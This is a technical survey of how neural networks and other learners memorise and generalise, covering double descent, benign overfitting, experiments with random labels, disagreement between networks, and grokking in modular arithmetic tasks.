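Test accuracy is worst when the number of nuisance features roughly equals the number of training examples, and it recovers as more features are added. Near that point, some combinations of nuisance features hardly vary across the examples, so using them to fit the labels requires very large weights. With more features, there are many ways to fit the labels exactly, and the model can do so with small weights.

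### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found the same pattern on real data and named it double descent. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gets larger. It falls while the model is too simple for the task, then rises as the model begins to fit accidents of the sample. Belkin and colleagues continued the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first fit every training example, and saw the error fall again.

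One experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits to train a model that computes N random functions of each image and learns only how to weight them. Among all the weightings that fit the training data exactly, the experiment used the one with the smallest weights. Test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the classifier was no better than guessing. With more functions, the error fell below the lowest value reached with fewer than 10,000, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many. The size of the weights rose and fell with the error.

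A fully connected network with one hidden layer behaved similarly on 4,000 digits. Its threshold was at about 40,000 parameters, one for each pair of example and class, which corresponds to roughly 50 hidden units. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, also showed a peak.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smoother fits. They fitted ten points on a line with 40 random functions and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the larger model's curve was visibly smoother, and its weights had a norm of 159 instead of 695. A larger model contains more of the functions that fit the data, so a learner biased towards small weights can find a smoother one. The explanation depends on that bias and on smooth functions being right for the task, whereas in Gning and Dohmatob's model small weights favour the noise.

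Regularisation such as weight decay can hide the peak by flattening it. Some large models also have too few parameters to reach it. By the same rule of one parameter per example and class, interpolating ImageNet would take about a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it at the time had.

### Benign overfitting

Double descent shows that a model can interpolate and still do well, but the MNIST labels are almost all correct. When many training labels are wrong, an interpolating model has to reproduce the errors. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this does no harm. In its setting, each label is a number equal to a linear function of the input plus random noise, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit every label exactly.

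The answer depends on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions (these λs are unrelated to weight decay). Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

- r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …)

If all the remaining variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If each variance is half the one before, r_k is 2 and R_k is 3, however many directions there are.

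Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times the number of examples n. The first k* directions are the strong ones, where the learner can estimate the signal, and the rest are weak. Bartlett and colleagues prove that fitting the noise raises the expected squared error by

noise variance × (k*/n + n/R_{k*})

up to constant factors. The first term is the ordinary cost of estimating k* weights from n noisy examples. The second is the cost of hiding the noise in the weak directions, and it is small only if there are far more of them than examples and their variances are similar. A further condition keeps the signal intact: the total variance divided by the largest single variance, r₀, must be small compared with n.

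For example, with 1,000 training examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001, k*/n and n/R_{k*} are both 0.01, so the added error is a constant times about 2% of the noise variance. r₀ is 20, well below 1,000. If there are instead as many directions as examples, all with the same variance, the added error is at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance, however large n is.

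The weak directions act like the nuisance coordinates in Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier. In both cases, many small corrections add up on the training example they were made for and mostly cancel on a new one.

In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the signal is instead in the weakest direction, with variance ε², and every noise direction has variance 1. When d exceeds n, r₀ also exceeds n, so the condition that protects the signal fails. Harmless overfitting therefore requires both many spare directions and a signal that is strong compared with each of them.

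With infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, benign overfitting requires the variances to decay at almost exactly one rate. For variances of the form 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), one of the paper's theorems shows that overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve in a finite space whose dimension grows faster than the number of examples. Adding a little noise of equal size in every direction is then enough, even if the original variances decay very fast.

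Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorems do not apply directly to deep networks. Even very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their parameters, violate the theorems' assumption that the inputs have independent components. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that when a learner minimises something other than the usual sum of squared weights, results can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian data.

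### Narrow spikes and broad bends

A function can fit a wrong label by departing from the correct rule only right next to the mislabelled example, or by departing from it over a wide region. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) illustrate this in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* with points on the line y = x and one stray point at x = 0.4. The stray point shifts an ordinary regression line over its whole range, and the line still misses it. A function that follows y = x everywhere except in a narrow spike at 0.4 fits all the points and is wrong only within the spike.

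They then compared three interpolating classifiers on 400 points spread evenly over a square, 80 of them labelled −1 at random and the rest +1. The best rule is to answer +1 everywhere. The nearest-neighbour rule answered +1 on 79% of the square, AdaBoost (a series of decision trees, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong) on 87%, and a random forest on 94%. On average, each wrong label caused errors on about 0.26% of the square under the nearest-neighbour rule but only 0.08% in the random forest. Every tree in the forest had thin strips of wrong answers around the mislabelled points, but the strips differed from tree to tree, so voting removed most of them.

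Local fitting worked even better with more dimensions. Wyner and colleagues repeated the test with 5,000 points in 20 dimensions, again with 20% of the labels wrong. AdaBoost disagreed with the best rule on 14% of fresh points after nine rounds, but on only 0.08% after 1,000 rounds.

A learner that interpolates its training data can generalise better than one that does not. In another test, the correct label depended on whether a point lay inside a circle, and 10% of labels were wrong, so no rule could have an error below 10%. AdaBoost and the random forest had errors of about 13%. A single decision tree, pruned so that it could not fit every point, had an error of 18% because it was too simple to approximate the circle.

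Nikolaou (2026) uses information theory to measure the difference between such learners in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. In the running example, one feature with eight possible values determines the correct label, 16 random bits are irrelevant, and 15% of the labels are wrong. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating learner stores the same amount of label noise, here about 0.6 bits per example. Learners differ in how much their predictions on new inputs depend on which noisy sample they were trained on. With 4,096 training examples, a full-depth decision tree's error rate was 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the best possible rule, and a random forest's was 0.5 points higher.

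The best learner in the comparison uses a lookup table for inputs in its training set. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same value of the informative feature. Its excess error was 0.1 points. Nikolaou built it as an illustration, and it requires knowing in advance which feature is informative.

Standard methods do not always produce narrow spikes. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Mind the spikes* that, for regression with a fixed number of input dimensions and under standard assumptions, a function that fits the noise without being much spikier than the smallest-norm interpolant keeps some excess error however many training examples there are. The result covers common kernel methods, which predict from an input's similarity to each training example, and infinitely wide networks with the usual ReLU activation function, in the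 regime where they behave like kernel methods. Adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating term to the activation function gave networks the spikes they needed. Finite networks modified this way fitted small, noisy, low-dimensional datasets and still generalised well.

Networks trained in the ordinary way often fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls overfitting tempered when the error on fresh examples settles above the best possible value but below the error from guessing. On a two-class version of MNIST with noisy training labels, interpolating networks and the nearest-neighbour rule both showed tempered overfitting. Networks whose training was stopped early approached zero test error as the training set grew.

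### Rules and facts

Some arbitrary labels are worth memorising. For example, "jumped" follows a rule, but "went" has to be learned separately. In all of the analyses above, memorised labels count as errors that a learner can at best tolerate. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) examines when one model can both learn a rule and memorise arbitrary labels.

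The inputs are random vectors with d coordinates. Most labels follow a rule, the sign of a fixed linear function of the input. The others are facts, set to +1 or −1 at random. The learner does not know which labels are which, so the facts look like ordinary label noise. But the scoring differs, because a model needs a low error both on the facts in its training set and when it applies the rule to fresh inputs.

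A linear model cannot both learn the rule and fit the facts well. The exact rule gets half the facts wrong, and weights that fit more of the facts are further from the rule. Changing the strength of regularisation only reduces one error by increasing the other.

Kernel methods can escape this. In high dimensions, the behaviour of the kernels that Farné and colleagues study depends on just two numbers, and a simple kernel that represents all of them is

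K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ measures the similarity of two inputs, and is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The first term is linear and lets the model learn the rule. The second term is negligible for unrelated inputs, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller, but large when a training example comes up again. It acts as a narrow spike on each stored example. Any kernel with a non-zero μ⋆ can fit all the facts if regularisation is weak enough.

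For the squared loss, Farné and colleagues found the exact balance at which memorising costs nothing. If a fraction φ of the labels are facts, the rule error is lowest when

regularisation strength + μ⋆² = μ₁² × (π / (2(1 − φ)²) − 1)

The spikes and the regularisation are interchangeable here because both keep the linear part from adjusting to fit the facts. If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, the best regularisation strength is zero, so the model both recalls every fact and has the lowest rule error possible for any kernel in this class. If μ⋆² is smaller, the model needs extra regularisation to learn the rule that well, and it then gets some facts wrong. If μ⋆² is larger, the model recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

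The ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² should be about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and about 5.3 when half are, regardless of the number of examples. The ratio is 0.36 for the kernel that corresponds to a wide layer of random ReLU units, and 0.09 for a kernel based on the error function, a smoother activation function. This fits the paper's finding that the ReLU kernel could combine nearly perfect recall with good generalisation and the error-function kernel could not. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, the two optima are close but do not coincide.

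These kernels are still slow to learn the rule. With the squared loss, ten times as much data divides the rule error by about 3.2. The best possible method, which does not store the facts, would divide it by 10. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate while also storing the facts.

They also tested networks that learn their own features, using 6,144 CIFAR-10 images. Cats had the label +1, dogs had −1, and 1,228 cars had random labels. After training each network, they froze everything but its last layer and refitted that layer with different strengths of regularisation. With random features, the regularisation strength that best separated new cats from new dogs got many car labels wrong. Features learned by a two-layer network reduced this conflict between generalising and memorising, and with those of a four-layer network, the best setting for cats and dogs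 also got every car label right. The test is easier than the theoretical model in one respect, because the facts to be memorised (the car labels) all belong to a separate class, whereas in the model they are scattered among the inputs that follow the rule.

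## Experiments with random labels

Farné and colleagues gave random labels only to the cars, so their networks still had a rule to learn for cats and dogs. If every image gets a random label, there is no rule to learn, so a network that fits the training set relies entirely on overfitting features and can do no better than guess on new examples.

Zhang and colleagues applied this design to deep networks in 2016. They adapted it from randomisation tests in statistics, in which researchers shuffle one variable to break its link with another and then check which results remain. They replaced only the labels and kept the images, networks and training settings the same, so any difference in the outcome must come from the labels.

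The random labels have to be independent of the images. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained a fully connected network on MNIST digits after replacing every label with one of the nine wrong ones. A 7 could have any label except 7, so the labels still depended on the images. The network's accuracy on test digits was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to avoid the true class. If the labels are drawn from all ten classes with equal probability, about a tenth are correct by chance and there is no such pattern to learn.

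### Fitting random labels and random pixels

Zhang and colleagues trained two convolutional networks (Inception and AlexNet) and two fully connected ones on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. These are the results without regularisation:

| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
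| Inception | 100% | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100% | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

All four networks could memorise almost the whole training set, but their test accuracy on true labels ranged from 51% to 86%. The ability to memorise is therefore a poor guide to how well a network generalises, which is also why generalisation bounds based on that ability alone fail. On ImageNet, a larger version of Inception fitted 95.20% of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes, but its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing.

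Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones by only a small constant factor. The loss stayed flat for a while and then fell quickly. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, attribute the initial delay to conflicting updates. Because the labels are random, similar images can have different labels, so their weight updates partly cancel until the network has begun to separate the images.

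The networks also reached zero training error when Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order or replaced them with Gaussian noise. The networks began to fit these inputs sooner than they began to fit photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to separate because they differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do. In another variant, they shuffled the pixels of all training and test images in the same order. This makes the images unrecognisable to people but leaves their link to the labels intact, so a network that fits them need not be overfitting.

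Inception fitted the training set perfectly whatever share of the labels was random, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. When only some labels were random, the network learned from the correct ones and also memorised the wrong ones.

Regularisation made less difference than the textbook account suggests. Weight decay and random cropping of the training images raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, data augmentation, weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training) raised it more, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but the lower figure still shows that the network had learned a great deal, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes. In most cases, regularisers also didn't prevent networks from memorising random labels. Inception fitted 87.81% of the random ImageNet labels with weight decay, and 91.18% with both weight decay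 and dropout. One exception was AlexNet, which could not fit random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay.

### Real data have easy and hard examples

Zhang and colleagues suspected that networks also use "massive memorization" on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing how networks train on real and random data.

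If a network stored each example separately, all examples should be about equally hard to fit. Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and many others wrong almost every time. When they replaced the images with noise, the counts varied only as much as chance would predict. With real images and random labels, the counts varied somewhat more than that, which suggests that the network still used some patterns that the images share.

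Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found a similar contrast in the order in which networks learn examples. They trained 27 copies of one network on ImageNet from different random starts. At each stage of training, for most images, either nearly all the copies were right or nearly all were wrong, so the copies were learning the images in much the same order. But networks trained on shuffled labels memorised the examples in different orders.

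Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example influenced the loss after later updates. In a small network trained on 1,000 digits, only a few examples had a large influence when the data were real, but nearly all did when the data were random. One would expect this if the network fits most real digits through patterns that many digits share, so that no single digit matters much.

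### Patterns before noise

When a training set contains both correct and random labels, networks tend to fit the correct ones first. Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

The learned function also became more complicated as the network began to fit the noise. Arpit and colleagues measured this by the share of validation images whose predicted class they could change with an alteration too small for a person to notice. The share was higher for networks trained on noise, and it rose sharply when a network went from fitting the correct labels to fitting the random ones.

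They then tested which regularisers hinder memorisation without harming learning. They trained networks with each regulariser at many strengths, some on real CIFAR-10 labels and some on random ones. Dropout gave the best trade-off of the single methods. It could greatly reduce the share of random labels that a network fitted while leaving its best validation accuracy on real labels almost unchanged. Combining dropout with training on deliberately altered images worked even better.

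This seems to conflict with the ImageNet result of Zhang and colleagues, whose network fitted more random labels with dropout and weight decay than with weight decay alone. But they did not vary the strength of dropout, and Arpit and colleagues conclude only that regularisers control how fast networks memorise. A network that memorises slowly can still fit most of the labels if it trains for long enough.

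### What random labels teach a network about images

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the images, though nothing about their classes. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. It fitted the second set faster than a network trained from scratch, whether that set had real or random labels. Larger weights can speed up training by themselves, so the researchers rescaled the weights to their original size between the two stages.

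Part of the benefit comes from the first layer. Small patches of photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Maennel and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the first-layer weights align on average with the principal directions of variation. The proof uses symmetry: neither the random labels nor the random starting weights have a preferred direction, so only the variation in the inputs can give the weights one.

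To check that this alignment caused the faster training, they skipped the training on random labels and drew the first-layer filters at random with the same covariance that such training produces. In a small network, this recovered almost all of the benefit. They also computed filters for three layers directly from the images, without labels. After 100 training steps on real labels, test accuracy was 40% with these filters and 31% with ordinary random ones. After 1,000 steps, the accuracies were 56% and 53%.

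The early layers of a network that has memorised random labels reflect general properties of images, so the network is more than a lookup table. These properties do not help it predict random labels on new images, because the labels are unrelated to the images.

Training on random labels can also slow later learning, as Maennel and colleagues found when they changed the initialisation scale and the number of random classes. Many units in the later layers had become specialised and stopped responding when the network moved to new data. The effect was smaller in wider networks. Even when training on random labels made later training faster, final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for a network trained from scratch.

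### Memorising networks disagree on new images

A nearest-neighbour rule built from the same data always gives the same answers. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested whether this is also true of networks that memorise. They trained three groups of 20 convolutional networks, one on CIFAR-10 with true labels, one with random labels, and one with random pixels in place of the images. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

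All three groups of networks came to agree almost perfectly on their training examples. On test images, the networks trained on true labels still largely agreed with each other. Those trained on random labels grew more and more confident but disagreed more and more. For a given test image, each of the ten classes was about equally likely to be their top prediction, depending on the starting weights. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed even more. These networks can't all have been giving each test image the label of the closest training image under a shared measure of distance, because then they would have agreed.

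Two earlier experiments support the same conclusion. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared the internal activity of five networks trained on the same random labels. The early layers were as similar to each other as those of networks trained on true labels. The later layers differed as much from each other as from those of a network trained on true labels. Gu and Tresp generated images that one network strongly assigned to one class, and fed them to other networks. Networks trained on true labels gave similar outputs for these images, even when their architectures differed. The outputs of networks trained on random labels diverged, and did so more as the share of random labels rose.

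### Disagreement as a measure of overfitting

If networks agree on what generalises and disagree on what they have memorised, their disagreement might reveal how much they overfit. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same real data with different random starting weights or different orders of examples. They measured how often the two networks in a pair gave different answers on test images, which requires no labels. If both networks have a test error of 10%, this disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. In practice, the test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

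Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Suppose that, for some set of images, 70% of networks answer "cat" and 30% answer "dog". Calibration means that 70% of these images really are cats and 30% are dogs. Then:

- Two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.
- A randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%.

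The first product in the second line covers cats that the network calls dogs, and the second covers dogs that it calls cats.

Random labels are an extreme case of the same equality between disagreement and error. If each network's answer on a new image is an independent draw from ten equally likely classes, two networks disagree 90% of the time, and each is wrong 90% of the time.

The equality fails when networks make the same mistakes. Two nearest-neighbour rules built from the same randomly labelled images never disagree, but both are wrong on about 90% of new images. Low disagreement therefore does not prove that networks generalise, although high disagreement is good evidence that at least some of them are wrong. Networks can also agree because they share a shortcut. In the stars-and-moons task, networks that all classify by location would mostly agree on images with random positions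 but would be wrong on half of them.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, so the estimate may be least reliable where test error is high. Checking the calibration on a new dataset also requires labels, which the method was meant to do without.

### Does memorising take longer with more data?

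If a network stored every example independently, the number of times it had to see an example before memorising it would not depend on how many others there were. Attri and Guth tested this with training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images. In one epoch a network sees each image once, so they counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. For n training examples, the results roughly followed

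t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

where a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was about the same in all three cases, between 72,000 and 78,000. With b = 75,000, the formula gives:

| Training data | Epochs with 3,125 examples | Epochs with 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 53 | 31 |

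The network needed to train on each example fewer times when there were more examples. This is unsurprising for true labels, because each example helps the network learn the others. But it also happened with random labels and random pixels, where other examples carry no information about an example's label.

A start-up phase of fixed length could explain much of this. The networks processed 108 examples per update, so 75,000 presentations correspond to about 700 updates. The formula therefore describes about 700 initial updates, whatever the data, followed by *a* passes through the training set. A smaller dataset provides fewer updates per epoch, so the same start-up phase takes more epochs. Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism, and they present the formula only as a description of their measurements, which used one run per setting.

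The result also depended on the training setup. In a second set of runs, the batch size and learning rate increased in proportion to the size of the dataset, which kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant. Networks still memorised random labels in fewer epochs when they had more data. With random pixels, more data no longer reduced the number of epochs, and networks with 12,500 or more examples did not memorise them all within 100 epochs.

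Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend. Their networks took more epochs to reach 100% training accuracy as the dataset grew, and the increase was much steeper when noise replaced some of the images. The two experiments differ in several ways:

- **Network and training.** Arpit and colleagues used fully connected networks with 4,096 units per layer. Attri and Guth used wide convolutional networks and a parameterisation designed to keep training stable as width changes.
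- **Finishing line.** Reaching 100% accuracy means fitting even the hardest example, and a larger dataset has more chances of containing a very hard one. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Attri and Guth report that the time to 100% also fell with more data.
- **Type of noise.** Arpit and colleagues replaced images with noise, which most resembles the random-pixel condition. That is also the condition in which Attri and Guth's result depended most on the batch size and learning rate.

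Capacity could matter too. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on random labels. The number of epochs needed rose exponentially with the fraction f of the network's storage capacity that the labels would fill:

epochs ≈ 12 × exp(11.1 f)

This gives about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. For a network of fixed size, f grows in proportion to the dataset, so memorising takes longer with more data. But Arpit and colleagues' networks were probably too large for this to explain their result. The first layer alone had about 3.2 million weights. At Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, it could store about 15 times the information in 50,000 digit labels. If their formula applied to these networks, filling a fifteenth of the capacity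 would only about double the time.

Counting updates instead of epochs removes some of the apparent disagreement. In Attri and Guth's first set of runs, the formula implies about 1,700 updates to memorise 3,125 random labels and about 17,000 to memorise 50,000, a tenfold increase for a dataset sixteen times larger. In the diffusion models studied in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which generate images instead of classifying them, the number of updates before memorisation grew in direct proportion to the dataset and did not depend on the batch size. In the networks that Arpit and colleagues trained, it grew faster than the dataset. The number of updates therefore rose with dataset size in all three cases, but the number per example fell in the first, stayed constant in the second and rose in the third.

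### From random labels to real ones

A network that can memorise random labels does not necessarily memorise real ones. Memorising is the only way to fit random labels, but a network trained on real labels can also use generalising features. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, makes this objection and proposes a test for networks trained on real labels. The test fits a simple classifier to shuffled labels, using the activity of the trained network's last hidden layer as input, and then evaluates the classifier on slightly altered copies of the training images. If the classifier recovers the shuffled labels better than chance, the layer must carry information that distinguishes individual images. In networks trained to tell pullovers from coats, this information was present alongside features that generalised, and dropout reduced it.

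Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, ran a similar test during training on ImageNet. They gave each image an extra label, chosen at random from 100,000, and trained one extra layer to predict it from the network's final features. The rest of the network learned only from the true labels. By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed when attached to an untrained network, so the ability came from what the network had learned.

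However, finding features that identify individual images does not show that the network needs them to classify those images. Similarly, probes of networks trained on corrupted labels can recover true classes that the networks' outputs get wrong. Becker and colleagues therefore also penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, and lowered training accuracy, as expected if the network had been overfitting. On CIFAR-100, a smaller set of photographs in 100 classes, the penalty lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged.

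Becker and colleagues suggest that details of individual images are useful on CIFAR-100 because it has too few examples of some kinds of image for the network to find features that generalise. The penalty helped on ImageNet only when they trained on a large part of the dataset, which supports this explanation. But the penalty may not have removed all memorisation. When they applied it to the last layer on ImageNet, random labels became easier to read from some of the earlier layers.

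## Experiments on timing: which solution training reaches first

Image classifiers trained on partly random labels fit the shared patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. On some small arithmetic tasks, networks instead memorise the whole training set first, stay close to chance on new examples for a long time, and then learn the general rule. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

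### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found the effect in networks that learn to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. Modular arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2, the remainder when 14 is divided by 12.

The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used division modulo 97, which gives 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. A two-layer Transformer with about 400,000 parameters was trained on a random half of them and tested on the rest, which served as an i.i.d. test set. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 lies between 4 and 6. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 updates. Test accuracy barely moved for the first 100,000 updates and approached 100% only after nearly a million.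 The test loss rose from about the 100th update to about the 100,000th before it began to fall, so early stopping would have ended the run long before the network generalised.

The delay between fitting the training data and generalising depends strongly on the amount of data. Power and colleagues trained networks to combine permutations of five objects, using 25% to 30% of the full table of combinations. Within this range, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% made it roughly six times as long. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 updates. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Networks did not learn some rules within the training budget. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they failed to generalise even with 95% of the table.

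### The rule inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network that has grokked computes its answers. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns addition into rotation. Each number a corresponds to an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The computation has three steps:

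1. The input weights convert a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb.
2. The middle of the network adds the two angles, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A full turn leads back to the starting point, so multiples of 113 drop out automatically.
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct and lower if it is not.

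The network adds these cosines for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency hardly separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1. Summed over all five frequencies with equal weights, that wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5.

To check this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

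They then tracked the rotation rule during training by measuring how much the network's fit to its training examples depended on those frequencies. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised without using them. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its training and test losses stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part shrank and the test loss suddenly fell. The network had therefore built most of the rule before its test accuracy jumped. Similarly, a half-learned core feature in the linear model still leaves many errors on new examples.

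### Circuit efficiency

A network with 100% training accuracy has no training mistakes left to correct, so it is not obvious why it should replace its solution. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two mechanisms inside the network, called circuits, contribute to its answers. One memorises the training examples and the other applies the rule.

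The usual training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in correct answers, so gradient descent keeps increasing the logits, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities. Larger logits generally require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with a small parameter norm (the length of the vector of all its parameters). If the circuit that computes the rule is more efficient than the memorising circuit, training can lower the total of loss and penalty by strengthening the first and weakening the second, even though every training answer is already correct.

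A delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn than the memorised answers. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, both right on the training set but only one right on the test set. Training could adjust only the strength of each table. Test loss fell late when the generalising table needed smaller weights for the same output but strengthened more slowly. When it needed larger weights, test loss stayed high, and when both tables strengthened equally fast, there was no delay.

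### The critical dataset size

Whether the rule is cheaper depends on how many examples there are to memorise. Let P_gen be the parameter norm that the rule needs to produce logits of a given size, and P_mem(D) the norm that memorising D examples needs. The rule already gives the right answer for any example added to the training set, so P_gen stays constant. A memorising circuit has to store the new example, so P_mem(D) rises. Varma and colleagues assume that memorising is cheaper for a handful of examples. If so, and if the table is large enough, the two costs are equal at some critical size:

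P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

Training with weight decay should end with the rule above the critical size and with memorisation below it. The strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor, which cancels out.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on addition modulo 113. They measured the parameter norm needed for memorising in networks trained on random labels, and the norm needed for the rule in networks whose logits came almost entirely from the rotation mechanism. For logits of a given size, the norm rose with the number of training examples in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the others. It also varied considerably between random starts, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some networks that used the rule.

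A more surprising prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table, then continued training on a small part of it. Below a certain number of examples, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, a result they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. In ordinary catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, but these networks had no new examples to learn.

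Near the critical dataset size, a trained network might also use both circuits. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six networks settled at a middling test accuracy, such as 83%. The theory allows but does not require this outcome. Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The same reasoning applies to the linear model in which strong weight decay causes overfitting. The core feature in that model is weak and needs large weights, so weight decay penalises memorising less than it penalises using the core feature.

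### Grokking without weight decay

Efficiency under weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-update run. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without some form of regularisation, but their main runs lasted only 40,000 updates, so a longer run might have given a different result. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient solutions.

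Theoretical work supports this suggestion. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) describes networks that start with large weights and at first behave like kernel methods. Gradient descent later moves them towards solutions with a larger margin, meaning that the correct class outscores the others by more relative to the size of the weights. This later change does not need weight decay. In experiments with two-layer networks, removing it made the transition less sharp but did not prevent it. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) mentions another example, a two-layer network by Gromov that groks modular arithmetic without explicit regularisation. Gning and Dohmatob prove that their linear model can also grok without explicit regularisation.

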